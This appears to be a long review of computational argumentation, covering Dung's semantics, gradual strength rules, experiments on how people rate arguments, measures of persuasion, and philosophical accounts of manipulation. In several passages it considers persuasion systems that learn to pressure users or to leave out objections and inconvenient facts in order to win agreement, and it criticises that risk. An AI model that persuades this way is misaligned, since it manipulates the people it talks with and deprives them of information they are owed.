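# Argument acceptability, persuasion and the risk of manipulation when computers argue with people

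## What acceptable, persuasive and manipulative mean

Computational argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that treats arguments as things a computer can store, compare, evaluate and produce. Some researchers work on formal theories for determining which arguments in a dispute survive objections. Others, mostly in natural language processing, build programs that find arguments in text, grade them or write new ones. A smaller group builds programs that argue with people. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, call such a program an automated persuasion system. It tries to persuade the user, through dialogue, to accept a chosen goal, such as joining a programme to give up smoking.

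Developers of a system that argues with people have to decide what it should aim for, and the obvious aim is to get more users to agree. If the arguments that best withstand criticism also change the most minds, a system tuned for agreement will argue well. Otherwise, the same tuning may lead the system to use other methods, such as pressuring users or leaving out inconvenient facts, even if the developer never wanted that. Which of these is closer to the truth is an empirical question, but the evidence is hard to interpret because "acceptable" has at least three meanings in this literature and "persuasive" has two.

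According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, scholars since ancient times have studied argument through logic, as an attempt to justify a conclusion; through rhetoric, as an attempt to persuade an audience; and through dialectic, as a move in an exchange between opponents. The formal theory that most computer scientists start from is essentially a theory of dialectic.

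### Acceptance in an argument graph

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced that theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which aims to give a scientific account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." Dung's first example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says negotiation is impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first then says that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first person wins.

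Dung's theory ignores what arguments are made of. An argument is a bare point, and all that matters about it is which other arguments attack it and which ones it attacks. A set of such points with arrows for the attacks is an argument graph (Dung's own term is "argumentation framework"). A small one is enough to show how the theory works. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, use this example, slightly reworded here:

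- A: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Somebody changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member. In this example, the conflict-free sets are the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, C}. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. {C} defends A because C attacks A's only attacker, B. Dung calls an argument "acceptable with respect to" a set that defends it, and he calls a set *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {C} and {A, C} are admissible, but {A} is not, because it has no member that attacks B.

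The *grounded extension* is the most cautious answer to the question of what to accept, and one can build it in rounds. Write F(S) for all the arguments that a set S defends, and begin with the empty set:

- F(∅) = {C}, because only an argument without attackers needs no defence.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C deals with B.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process has stopped.

The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, so A and C are "accepted". B is "rejected" because an accepted argument attacks it. An argument that is neither accepted nor attacked by an accepted argument is "undecided". A lost its standing when B attacked it and regained it when C defeated B. This recovery is called *reinstatement*.

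Some graphs give a less clear result. In a textbook example called the Nixon diamond, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another concludes that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The two arguments attack each other, so neither is free of attackers, the grounded extension is empty, and both stay undecided. Dung also defines a less cautious standard, the *preferred extension*, which is an admissible set not contained in any larger admissible set. The Nixon diamond has two of these, one for each side. Even within the formal theory, then, whether an argument is acceptable depends on how cautious the reasoner is.

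Whether an argument is acceptable also depends on how the graph is drawn. B and C make contradictory claims, so it is defensible to have them attack each other. The grounded extension of the battery graph is then empty, and A is no longer in it. The theory also covers only the objections that someone has added to the graph. Suppose Alex's neighbour points out that Alex changes batteries at home, so a closed garage proves nothing. This new argument, D, attacks C. The rounds now yield {D} and then {D, B}, and A has the status "rejected", although its wording is unchanged.

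### Strength as a number

Accepted, rejected and undecided make a coarse scale. Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, point out that two levels of evaluation can be too few for applications with many arguments, such as debate platforms on the web. A *gradual semantics* gives each argument a numerical strength instead, computed from the strengths of the arguments connected to it. The best-known rule is the "categoriser" that Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed in 2001:

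strength of an argument = 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths)

An argument without attackers gets 1. For the battery graph the sums are short:

- C = 1
- B = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5
- A = 1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A is accepted in Dung's theory and yet weaker than C, because B still costs it something after C has defeated B. Bonzon and colleagues list this as a principle called void precedence: an argument with no attackers ranks strictly above any argument that has one, however well defended. (Human raters show a similar discount, for reasons still in dispute.)

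An argument's numerical strength can be a poor guide to whether it is formally accepted. Adding D to the graph lowers A's strength only from 0.67 to 0.6, but changes its status from accepted to rejected. If A instead has three attackers, each defeated by C, its strength is 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. Dung's theory still accepts A, even though it now ranks below B, which is rejected but has a strength of 0.5. Bonzon and colleagues call the property that would rule out this ranking "attack vs full defense" and show that the categoriser lacks it.

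When arguments attack each other in a circle, a single pass cannot determine their strengths. The usual method, which *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) describes for graphs with both attacks and supports, is to start from initial values, combine the influences on each argument, update its value, and repeat until the values settle. With the two Nixon arguments starting at 1, the categoriser gives each 0.5, then 0.67, 0.6 and 0.625, and approaches about 0.618. The categoriser therefore gives them equal strengths, whereas the grounded extension only leaves both undecided.

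Many other rules exist, and they disagree. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) lists one that favours the number of attackers over their quality and another that does the reverse. No ranking can always give priority to both. In a small example from Bonzon and colleagues, an argument with two weakened attackers ranks above an argument with a single full-strength attacker under the categoriser, but below it under two rules that compare the number of attackers first.

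A newer rule, from *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), changes the ranking in the battery graph. It keeps the attackers' strengths in the denominator and adds the defenders' weighted strengths to the numerator. With the default weight of 0.6 for defence, and every attack at full strength, C still gets 1 and B still gets 0.5, but A gets (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.07. The defended argument, A, now ranks above C, which nobody attacked. The calculation can't establish which ranking is right. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues looked for a justification of the idea that fewer attackers is better and, apart from appeals to experiments, found only a claim that the principle is "natural".

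### What people accept and what deserves acceptance

Formal acceptability depends on an argument's position in a graph, whereas *judged acceptability* is how far people say they accept an argument, or its conclusion, when asked. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues used a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", and they asked about the conclusion of A, that the car will halt. A person can believe the car will halt because cars like Alex's usually do, and still think the argument about the battery is poor. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked participants to judge dialogues step by step and observed that people draw on their own knowledge and do not necessarily disclose it. A rating of a conclusion therefore reflects what people already believe as well as the argument they were given.

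*Normative quality* is how good an argument is by some independent standard, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The most widely used standard goes back to the philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, who wrote in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense* that an argument needs acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and support it sufficiently. Some thirty years later, in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair concluded that these criteria still have a place, though "in much-modified roles". Researchers who grade arguments by computer use criteria closely derived from them. In the scheme that *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) describes as the field's most common, an argument is cogent if its premises are rationally worthy of belief, bear on the conclusion, and together make the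 conclusion rational to draw.

Argument C does badly by this standard. Its premise, that the garage was closed, is relevant to whether anybody changed the battery and may well be true, but it is weak support because people change batteries in driveways. The categoriser still gives C the highest possible strength because the graph contains no objection to it. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their scores measure "structural sufficiency", meaning robustness against the attacks somebody has entered into the graph, whereas the older philosophical notion of sufficiency also covers objections that a critic could be expected to raise.

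The word "acceptability" is ambiguous even within a single scheme. The scheme that Romberg and colleagues describe uses it as a normative standard for premises, meaning that they are *worthy* of belief. At the level of a whole discussion, it uses the same word for argumentation that the target audience judges acceptable.

Normative quality is also less independent in practice than in theory, because people have to grade it. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets of graded arguments and report that agreement between annotators is generally moderate, which dataset creators tend to attribute to the task's subjectivity. For 45 of the datasets, the creators gave no information about their annotators' backgrounds. In studies of whether "high-quality" arguments persuade, the quality score is often the average opinion of a few students or crowd workers.

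None of this makes the formal theories wrong, just as people's poor reasoning with probabilities doesn't refute probability theory. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues argue that models such as Dung's describe the logical status of arguments within a set and do not aim to capture persuasiveness. But if accepted arguments turned out not to persuade, designers could not treat a win in the formal game as a win with the user. In Polberg and Hunter's example of a doctor urging a patient to stop smoking, holding the winning position and convincing the patient "can be two completely different things". Hadoux and colleagues kept Dung's graphs as a map of which argument answers which, but dropped his rules of acceptance because they wanted to predict how a user is likely to behave and saw no reason to assume that users follow any principle of rationality.

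Instead of using those rules, their system models the user's beliefs and concerns. Belief is how far the user thinks an argument is true. What they call a *concern* is something that matters to the user and that an argument raises or addresses. In their example, a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by near a university. The donation would pay for cancer research and for hearing equipment, and the passer-by has no reason to doubt either claim. The fundraiser guesses that the passer-by is a professor, and so leads with the research.

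### Measuring whether anyone was persuaded

*Perceived persuasiveness* is people's rating of how convincing a message is, or how convincing they expect others to find it. *Persuasion success* is a change in what people believe, want or do, in the direction the persuader intended. A study that collects only these ratings has not measured persuasion success.

The simplest way to measure persuasion is to have people rate their agreement with a claim before and after they get the arguments. The change in ratings alone overstates the arguments' effect, because people's answers also move for other reasons. Some people think the question over because they are asked it twice, and others guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a group's average support for a road toll rises from 40 to 48 on a hundred-point scale after a talk with an arguing program, while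 a control group that chatted with the same program about cooking rises from 40 to 45. The arguments then account for three of the eight points. The comparison is fair only if people were assigned to the groups at random, since otherwise those who got the arguments may have been easier to persuade from the start.

Researchers can answer different questions depending on what the control group receives. Hadoux and colleagues compared their system with a baseline that also argued but took no account of the user's beliefs and concerns. This design can show that one way of choosing arguments works better than another, but not that arguing works better than presenting no arguments.

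Choices are stronger evidence of persuasion than ratings. Signing up for the smoking programme takes effort, so politeness towards the experimenter explains less of it. But choices are also a less sensitive measure, because a yes-or-no outcome records a failure when somebody moves a long way towards quitting and still doesn't sign up. Both measures, when taken minutes after a conversation, are limited evidence of what people will think or do over the following month.

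A positive correlation between arguments' acceptability ratings and the belief change they produce would help a designer predict which arguments work, but it would not show that acceptability causes persuasion. Readers who already lean towards a conclusion tend to rate arguments for it generously, and they may also be easier to persuade. Belief change can also affect the ratings, because a person who has just changed her mind has good reason to think well of the argument that preceded the change. Plain, confident writing might raise both ratings and belief change even if the logic contributes nothing. Having one group rate the arguments and measuring belief change in another prevents belief change from affecting the ratings, but writing style would still be a possible cause of both.

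An experiment can do better by randomly assigning the arguments people read. In the battery example, half the participants could read A and B while the other half read A, B and C. The wording of A is the same for everybody and only its formal status differs, so a difference in belief between the groups would be an effect of adding the defence. Some ambiguity remains, because C is also an extra sentence with its own information about the garage. Experimenters also cannot randomly assign *judged* acceptability, because participants decide for themselves whether to accept a better-defended argument. This makes a causal claim about acceptance much harder to establish than a causal claim about texts.

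Misra and colleagues found that their structural scores do not correlate with human labels of convincingness. Unstable scoring is unlikely to explain this, because the scores are fairly stable. When six language models each judged the attacks between arguments and the rule computed scores from those judgments, the models' rankings agreed at about 0.62, where 1 means identical order. When the same models ranked the arguments directly, agreement was 0.31 to 0.34. The finding separates an argument's standing in the graph from how convincing people say it is, but leaves open whether well-defended arguments change anyone's beliefs.

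### Influence that counts as manipulation

If a system can persuade by means other than good arguments, we need to know which of those means are objectionable. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families.

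In one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but hardly anything that people do to each other in ordinary life. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A plausible example is a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation and so mentions the 90% survival rate but never the 10% mortality rate.

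*Trickery* accounts say that a manipulator leads the target into a mistake. The plainest example is a false belief, but an unwarranted emotion or attention fixed on the wrong thing also counts. Iago's manipulation of Othello fits this account well. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account but argues that it fails.

*Pressure* accounts focus on how unpleasant or difficult it is to refuse. A doctor who lets a patient see that turning down a drug will upset the doctor makes it awkward to refuse, though far from impossible. Most proponents claim only that such pressure is one form of manipulation.

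Many people would call it manipulation when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. A pressure account classes it that way, but the other two have trouble doing so, because the parent knows exactly what is going on and the phone may be as good as the teenager says. In the surgeon's case, the hidden-influence account applies easily, but a pressure account does not, because nobody pressures the patient. To class the case as manipulation, a defender of the trickery view would have to argue that a true statistic can still distort what the patient feels or attends to.

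Each account misses clear cases, so some philosophers combine them as alternatives. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Adding a third alternative gives a workable broad definition: influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. This definition does not explain what the three have in common, and statutes define the term in their own way, but it covers both the nagging and the surgeon examples. Manipulation can be wrong even when it is well meant. According to the encyclopedia entry, few philosophers, if any, hold that it is wrong only when it harms its target. This matters for the many persuasion systems whose stated purpose is to improve the user's health.

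A persuader can also manipulate someone with good arguments. Suppose a persuader wants a listener to believe that Alex's car will halt, but knows that Alex changes batteries at home. The persuader presents A, concedes B, answers it with C, and leaves out D, the one argument that would have overturned the result. A is accepted in the graph the listener has seen, and each premise offered in support of it may be true. The omission has still steered the listener, and under a trickery account, this counts as manipulation if the resulting belief is false.

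It is less clear whether a program can manipulate in the full sense, because several of the definitions depend on the manipulator's intentions, and a program may have none to hide. Under Michael Klenk's less demanding account, which the encyclopedia also discusses, manipulation is influence by someone who disregards whether their method reveals reasons to the target. A developer who lets a system choose each argument only by its predicted effect has built that disregard into the design, even if every sentence the system produces is true.

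## Experiments on whether people rate arguments as the formal theory does

A developer who wants to use Dung's theory to choose arguments needs to know whether people accept the arguments that are acceptable under it. Since 2010, several research groups have tested this in similar ways. They write short arguments in plain language that together form a known argument graph, then ask people how far they accept an argument or its conclusion. People's ratings mostly move in the direction the theory predicts, but often by less than predicted, and researchers still disagree about why.

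### The car battery in Dubai

The battery example comes from the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues, 2010). The participants were twenty people the researchers approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. Each person read six sets of arguments, one of them about Alex's car. For each set, they saw argument A alone, then A with its attacker B, and then A with both B and the defender C, and each time they rated A's conclusion from 1 ("certainly false") to 7 ("certainly true"). The table gives the average ratings over all six sets, next to the results of the formal rules.

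| What people read | Average rating of A's conclusion | A's status in Dung's theory | A's strength under the categoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | accepted | 1 |
| A and B | 4.0 | rejected | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 5.2 | accepted | 0.67 |

The attack lowered the rating of A's conclusion by 1.9 points, and the defence restored 1.2 of them. Argument C is about a closed garage and doesn't mention whether the car will halt, so people were evidently following the chain from C to B to A. But Dung's theory gives A the same status with and without the defeated objection, whereas participants rated its conclusion lower with the objection than without it. Their ratings fall in the same order as the categoriser's strengths. Rahwan and colleagues had thought the opposite result was also possible, because seeing an objection fail might make an argument look stronger than if nobody had challenged it.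 The GRASP rule gives a defended argument a bonus of that kind, but these participants did not.

A check on the materials offers one possible reason for the shortfall. Eighteen other people rated the conclusion of B at 5.1 when they read B alone and at 4.1 when they also read C. In the formal theory, C defeats B completely, but a rating of 4.1 is near the midpoint of the scale, which stands for "as false as true". People who think the battery is about as likely to work as not have good reason not to return fully to 5.9 on whether the car will halt.

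Rahwan and colleagues proposed another explanation, which they call a suspension of disbelief. They suggest that participants could think of many objections to arguments like these but set them aside for the experiment. When the experimenter raises an objection, some participants start considering their own as well, and those doubts remain after C has countered B.

Another experiment used a graph on which the formal standards disagree. In one example, argument A is that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying. Argument B, which attacks A, is that Cody is a bird and so flies. Two more arguments attack B: Cody is a rabbit, so not a bird, and Cody is a cat, so not a bird. These two also attack each other, since Cody can't be both. The grounded extension is empty, so A is not accepted under that standard. There are two preferred extensions, one with the rabbit argument and one with the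 cat argument, and A belongs to both. Among 47 new participants, the two conflicting arguments restored confidence in A about as well as a single argument against B did. This favours the preferred standard, and the reasoning is sensible because Cody is not a bird either way. However, with only about two dozen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

### Why the recovery is incomplete

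Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment online in 2021 with volunteers recruited through personal contacts. Of 130 people, 103 gave complete answers. The average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after the attack and the defence. This drop of 0.4 points is smaller than the original 0.7, but it comes from five times as many people and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

They then ran two variations to test the suspension-of-disbelief explanation. In one, 96 people read A, B and C together and gave a single rating. If the sudden arrival of an objection ends the suspension of disbelief, their average should have been above 5.21. It was 5.12, which is not significantly different. In the other variation, 110 people first read general rules covering all three arguments, for instance that a battery works if somebody changed it the same day. The researchers expected people who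 knew from the start how A could fail to give lower initial ratings, which would then fall little or not at all. Instead, ratings were higher at both stages, and the drop between them was about as large as before.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues took these results as evidence against the explanation. The all-at-once variation seems a weaker test than they suggest, because the experimenter still raises an objection, only sooner. It is more useful for checking whether repeated questioning caused the low final rating. It probably didn't, because people who rated the conclusion once gave it the same final rating as people who rated it three times.

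The most damaging alternative explanation is that participants understood the arguments as forming a different attack graph from the one intended. B's conclusion and A's premise contradict each other, so a reader can take either as a reason against the other. Cramer and Guillaume checked this in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (2018) with 27 students and 14 researchers who specialise in formal argumentation. Only 17% of the students' judgments and 44% of the experts' treated the attacks in the Dubai materials as one-way, as intended. Most treated them as mutual. If B and C attack each other, B can defend itself against C, and A belongs to one preferred extension but not the other. A rating between acceptance and rejection would then roughly fit Dung's theory, so the incomplete recovery may not be a departure from it.

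Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues could not rule out several other causes. Argument A always came first, and people may give more credence to what they hear first. Participants may also have used their own knowledge of cars. The all-at-once task may have been tiring, which could have pushed answers towards the neutral midpoint. In that group, 26% left the survey unfinished, against 21% and 15% in the other two.

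Even if someone excluded all of these, the result would support only a narrow principle, because the experiments compared A only with itself, with and without an attacker. Void precedence also ranks an unattacked argument above a different argument that is attacked, and the experiments did not include that comparison.

### What people already know about weather and romance

Background knowledge is easier to study when texts on different topics share the same formal structure. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (2014), used such texts with 161 people online, each of whom read one of eight short texts. In the political one, a politician argues that the citizens of a region would be poorer after independence, and a financial expert counters with a scientific document. Under the formal theory they used, which Henry Prakken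 and Giovanni Sartor had developed for legal reasoning, the expert's argument prevails. In a longer version, a moderator points to newer research that disputes the document, and under the theory the question then stays open.

| Topic | Short version: sided with the favoured speaker | Longer version: could not tell who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0% | 63.2% |
| Politics | 63.2% | 68.4% |
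| Buying a used car | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Romance | 68.8% | 16.0% |

The formally correct answer was the most common one in seven of the eight texts. The exception was the longer romance text, where 48% sided with the speaker whom the short version had disfavoured. Cerutti and colleagues could not tell whether the topic caused this, because that text also had a slightly different formal structure.

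The short texts on weather, cars and romance had identical structures, so they are easier to compare. More people declined to take sides over the weather than over the car (45% versus 32%), and many of them gave reasons that were not in the text. One wrote that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." With about twenty readers per text, this difference could be due to chance.

Readers also rated how far they agreed that the favoured speaker was the more trustworthy one. In the formal theory, this preference settles the dispute. The median agreement was 6.5 out of 7 for the used car and only 2 for the romance, yet almost the same share of readers sided with the favoured speaker in both. The romance readers seem to have reached the theory's verdict without holding the preference it depends on, so a match between people's verdicts and a theory's is weak evidence that people reason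 as the theory does.

### Which standard of acceptance fits best

For their main experiment in 2018, Cramer and Guillaume kept only arguments that most people in their pilot studies had read as intended. They gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg, who answered alone, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then answered alone again. Only the final answers counted. The experiment included discussion because people solve logical puzzles better in groups. The students marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", and were told to accept an argument unless the other arguments gave a reason to reject it.

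On the simple graph of A, B and C, large majorities accepted A and C and rejected B, except on one topic. When A was a news report that Donald Trump had shot a lion, 40% accepted it and 40% rejected it, presumably because people found the report hard to believe regardless of its position in the graph.

When two defenders attacked each other, as in the Cody example, the preferred standard predicted nearly every answer about A and B in the scientific and mathematical topics, and the grounded standard almost none. In a harder case, three arguments attacked each other in a circle and also attacked B, which attacked A. The grounded and preferred standards leave all five arguments undecided. A less familiar standard, CF2, accepts as many arguments in the circle as it can without conflict, which here means one at a time. Any of the three defeats B, so CF2 rejects B and accepts A. Of the students'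 answers about A and B, 56% matched CF2, 12% matched the other two standards, and 32% matched none of the three. Only 25 students saw this graph, all with the same scientific topic.

The follow-up, *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), used twelve graphs of three to eight arguments and a fictional setting that left little room for background knowledge. The reader is looking for buried treasure on an island, and the islanders say where to dig and whom not to trust. For instance, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is a treasure in front of the well. The 61 students also saw a drawing of each graph, so they did not have to guess which arguments attacked which.

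This time the grounded extension predicted 75.0% of the answers and CF2 75.5%, but the preferred standard predicted only 68.4%. The grounded extension had done badly a year earlier. It did better this time because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so someone who answered "undecided" every time would have matched it on 80% of the arguments.

Cramer and Guillaume tried to separate people who took this shortcut from people who worked through the graphs. They excluded 12 students whose answers were often inconsistent with each other. Of the other 49, 22 answered in line with the grounded extension and 27 did not. Among the 27, CF2 predicted 79.8% of answers and the grounded extension 73.1%. Part of that gap comes from the sorting, since students were put in this group for giving at least one consistent answer that the grounded extension did not predict. CF2 also beat the preferred standard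 by six percentage points in this group, which is harder to attribute to the sorting. A system that assumed a single standard for all its users would have misjudged many of these students, even though they were working on a puzzle with the graph in front of them.

### Accepting the argument with the preferred value

Under all these standards, an attack has the same force for everyone. In Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation frameworks, its force depends on the audience. Each argument promotes a value, such as life or property, and an attack fails if the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's. These frameworks suit moral and legal disputes, in which people may agree on the arguments but disagree about which values matter most.

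*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments with Argentine students. The first two, with 64 and 62 students, used a story about Martina, a diabetic who has lost her insulin and considers entering Carla's house to take some of hers. Students read four arguments, said which values each one promoted and which arguments defeated which, and picked the winning arguments. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the winners from these answers. In the first experiment, they could predict 72% of choices just from whether an argument promoted the student's preferred value. Bench-Capon's full model predicted 70% and Dung's theory 66%, and the margins of error overlapped. In the second experiment, values alone predicted 63% of choices, while Bench-Capon's model and Dung's theory each predicted 69%. The researchers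 think the order probably changed because they had asked students to score each value separately instead of comparing them.

Nineteen of the 62 students in the second experiment also added their own arguments or comments. One suggested that Martina could phone Carla and ask, and several pointed out that Carla might need the insulin herself. An argument graph drawn before the conversation would not have included either point.

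The third experiment is the most revealing, because most of the 56 students who took part saw the attack as intended. Argument A was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he committed the crime. Argument B was that the evidence had been obtained illegally, so a court could not use it. Seventy percent agreed that B attacks A, and only 18% that A attacks B. Nothing attacks B, so it is acceptable under both Dung's theory and Bench-Capon's, whatever the audience's values. But only 41% of the students accepted B, including the 14% who accepted both arguments, while 45% accepted A alone. Values alone predicted 60% of the judgments, Bench-Capon's theory 49% and Dung's 45%.

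In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two versions of a similar case, one arguing for conviction and the other for acquittal, with the same pattern of attacks. Nobody chose exactly the set of arguments that Bench-Capon's model accepts. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since asking which arguments "win" invites people to pick one. Together, the experiments give fair evidence that people favour arguments for values they already hold, even when they recognise an objection. The evidence that attacks don't matter is weaker, because the second experiment suggests they do.

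### Staged dialogues about flu vaccines

Polberg and Hunter chose flu vaccination, a subject on which participants were likely to have their own views. They wrote two dialogues about it, using information from American and British health authorities, and recruited people online to judge one or both. The first dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff do not need flu shots. The other speaker replies that staff are often exposed to the virus. The first speaker objects that the virus is only airborne, so a mask is enough, and later that the vaccine causes flu. The second speaker answers that the virus also spreads by touch, and that the vaccine only causes side effects that people mistake for flu. If each reply counts as a one-way attack on the statement it answers, the second speaker wins.

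The dialogue appeared in five steps, and earlier statements stayed on the screen. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale or answered "don't know", and explained their ratings, including any change of mind. They also described how the statements were related, from "a good reason against" to "a good reason for". At the end, they said which statements they had come across before. Language and attention checks screened out people who could not follow the text or were clicking at random.

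Participants did not all see the graph the researchers had intended. Some said that two statements were connected but could not say how. Many saw some statements as supporting others, although Dung's theory has only attacks. They also saw attacks that were not in the intended graph, many of which Polberg and Hunter could trace to indirect conflicts in it. For example, the point about touch attacks the point about masks, which attacks the case for vaccinating staff, which attacks the opening claim. A reader who skips the middle of this chain may well see the point about touch as an attack on the opening claim.

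One way to handle this variety is the constellation approach, which assigns probabilities to several possible graphs. Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that a user reads C's attack on B in the battery example as one-way, and a 70% chance that the user reads it as mutual. B attacks A in both cases. The grounded extension contains A only in the one-way graph, so the probability that A is accepted is 0.3. A separate approach assigns each argument a degree of belief. Some versions of it allow a user to disbelieve an argument that nobody has attacked, which suits users who don't voice their objections.

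Polberg and Hunter also found that giving people new and correct information did not necessarily change their beliefs. Somebody could read for the first time that the flu virus spreads by touch and still hold the same view about flu shots for hospital staff. This is not always a failure of reasoning, since the person may, for example, doubt the statement, have a different objection to vaccination, or have agreed with the conclusion all along. Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory and its results as indicative.

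### From ratings to a theory of good argument

Rahwan and colleagues wanted their data to help theorists choose between rival semantics. Theorists usually defended a semantics with an example in which it gave the intuitively right answer, until somebody found another example with the same structure in which it gave the wrong one. If intuitions are to decide which semantics is better, it seems better to collect them from many people than to rely on the theorist's own.

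Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, went further by using ratings to help motivate a new semantics. They took CF2's success with students as a reason to doubt principles that CF2 violates, including the requirement that an accepted set defend all its members. They also derived SCF2 from two principles that they defend as reasonable in themselves. But the empirical part of their case is weak. In the treasure experiment, CF2 had done no better overall than the grounded extension, which does satisfy the defence requirement. SCF2's advantage over CF2 was not statistically significant.

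Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object to inferring how people should argue from how they do argue. Besides the comparison with probability theory, they point out an awkward consequence of the idea that fewer attackers is better. If every objection weakens its target, even after the objection has been refuted, a debater benefits from raising as many silly objections as possible. Prakken, one of the three, allows a more modest role for the data. In his view, a normative theory should use concepts that people find natural, such as argument and counterargument, so that they can follow it, but its verdicts may still differ from theirs. The researchers who ran the value-based experiments likewise say that such data can inform a normative model, but they do not say that the data can validate or refute it.

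The modest view seems right, though it should add that ratings are directly relevant when the only defence of a principle is that it is "natural", because evidence that people do not find it natural removes that defence. Evidence that they do find it natural would not show that the principle is correct. In the Argentine experiment, 45% of students accepted the case for conviction but not the objection that the evidence was illegal. That result is useful to a lawyer addressing a jury, but it gives a judge no reason to admit the evidence.

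### From winning a dialogue to convincing someone

A persuasion system has the same problem as the lawyer, but these experiments are weaker evidence about it than their results might suggest. They measure judged acceptability. The fall from 5.9 to 4.0 on whether Alex's car will halt is a change of belief, but Alex is fictional, and the participants knew nothing about the car until the experimenter told them. They had no earlier opinion to defend and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The treasure island scenario was deliberately even further from ordinary disagreement. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues included one contested subject, animal testing, and report that its ratings did not stand out from the rest. But they asked how far people accepted a conclusion after reading prepared arguments, and did not compare the answers with those people's earlier views.

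Polberg and Hunter came closest to measuring persuasion, because they recorded people's agreement with real claims about vaccines several times during a dialogue. But participants were watching two other people argue, so they could not respond, and nobody addressed the reasons they had given for disagreeing. The study also had no control group that rated the same statements repeatedly without reading the replies.

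The evidence is still enough to reject the assumption that a formal win guarantees agreement. The objection about illegal evidence had no attacker and most students recognised it as an attack, yet fewer than half accepted it. A system that stopped arguing once its argument was in the grounded extension would often stop too early, or would be using a graph that the user did not share. The results do not show that formal structure is useless for persuasion, since adding a defence raised belief in the conclusion in the battery experiments. A designer who had to answer an objection would be wise to have a defence ready.

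Rahwan and colleagues suggested that, since a refuted objection still lowers confidence, an artificial agent may do better to avoid discussion that could reveal an objection, even one it can answer. Their experiment supports this only for an audience that would not otherwise have thought of the objection. It did not test whether answering an objection works better than keeping quiet when people already hold it, as they usually do when a system argues with them about smoking or vaccines. The advice also raises an ethical problem. Leaving out an objection that has a good answer may do little harm, but a system that learns to avoid objections because they lower ratings would probably also avoid the ones it cannot answer.

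## Message studies comparing rated argument strength with attitude change

Researchers in psychology and communication were measuring which messages change attitudes long before anyone tested argument graphs on people. In a typical experiment, they write two versions of a message about a real issue, such as smoking or exams, randomly assign people to read one of them, and then compare the two groups' attitudes. This measures persuasion more directly than asking people whether Alex's car will halt. The results show that better arguments are, on average, modestly more persuasive. They give much less support to the common practice in public health and advertising of asking people which of several messages they find most convincing and then using that one.

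### Two routes to persuasion

Much of this research tests the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in a 1986 book. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the substance of a message. The model describes a continuum between two routes to persuasion. People who elaborate a lot take the *central route*. They examine the arguments, and their attitude depends on whether their thoughts while doing so are mostly favourable. People who elaborate little take the *peripheral route* and rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an expert or assuming that a product with many buyers must be good.

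How carefully people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. The model predicts that argument quality will make a large difference to people who have both, and little difference to everyone else. In an example from *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), somebody buying a house is more motivated to examine the arguments than somebody buying detergent.

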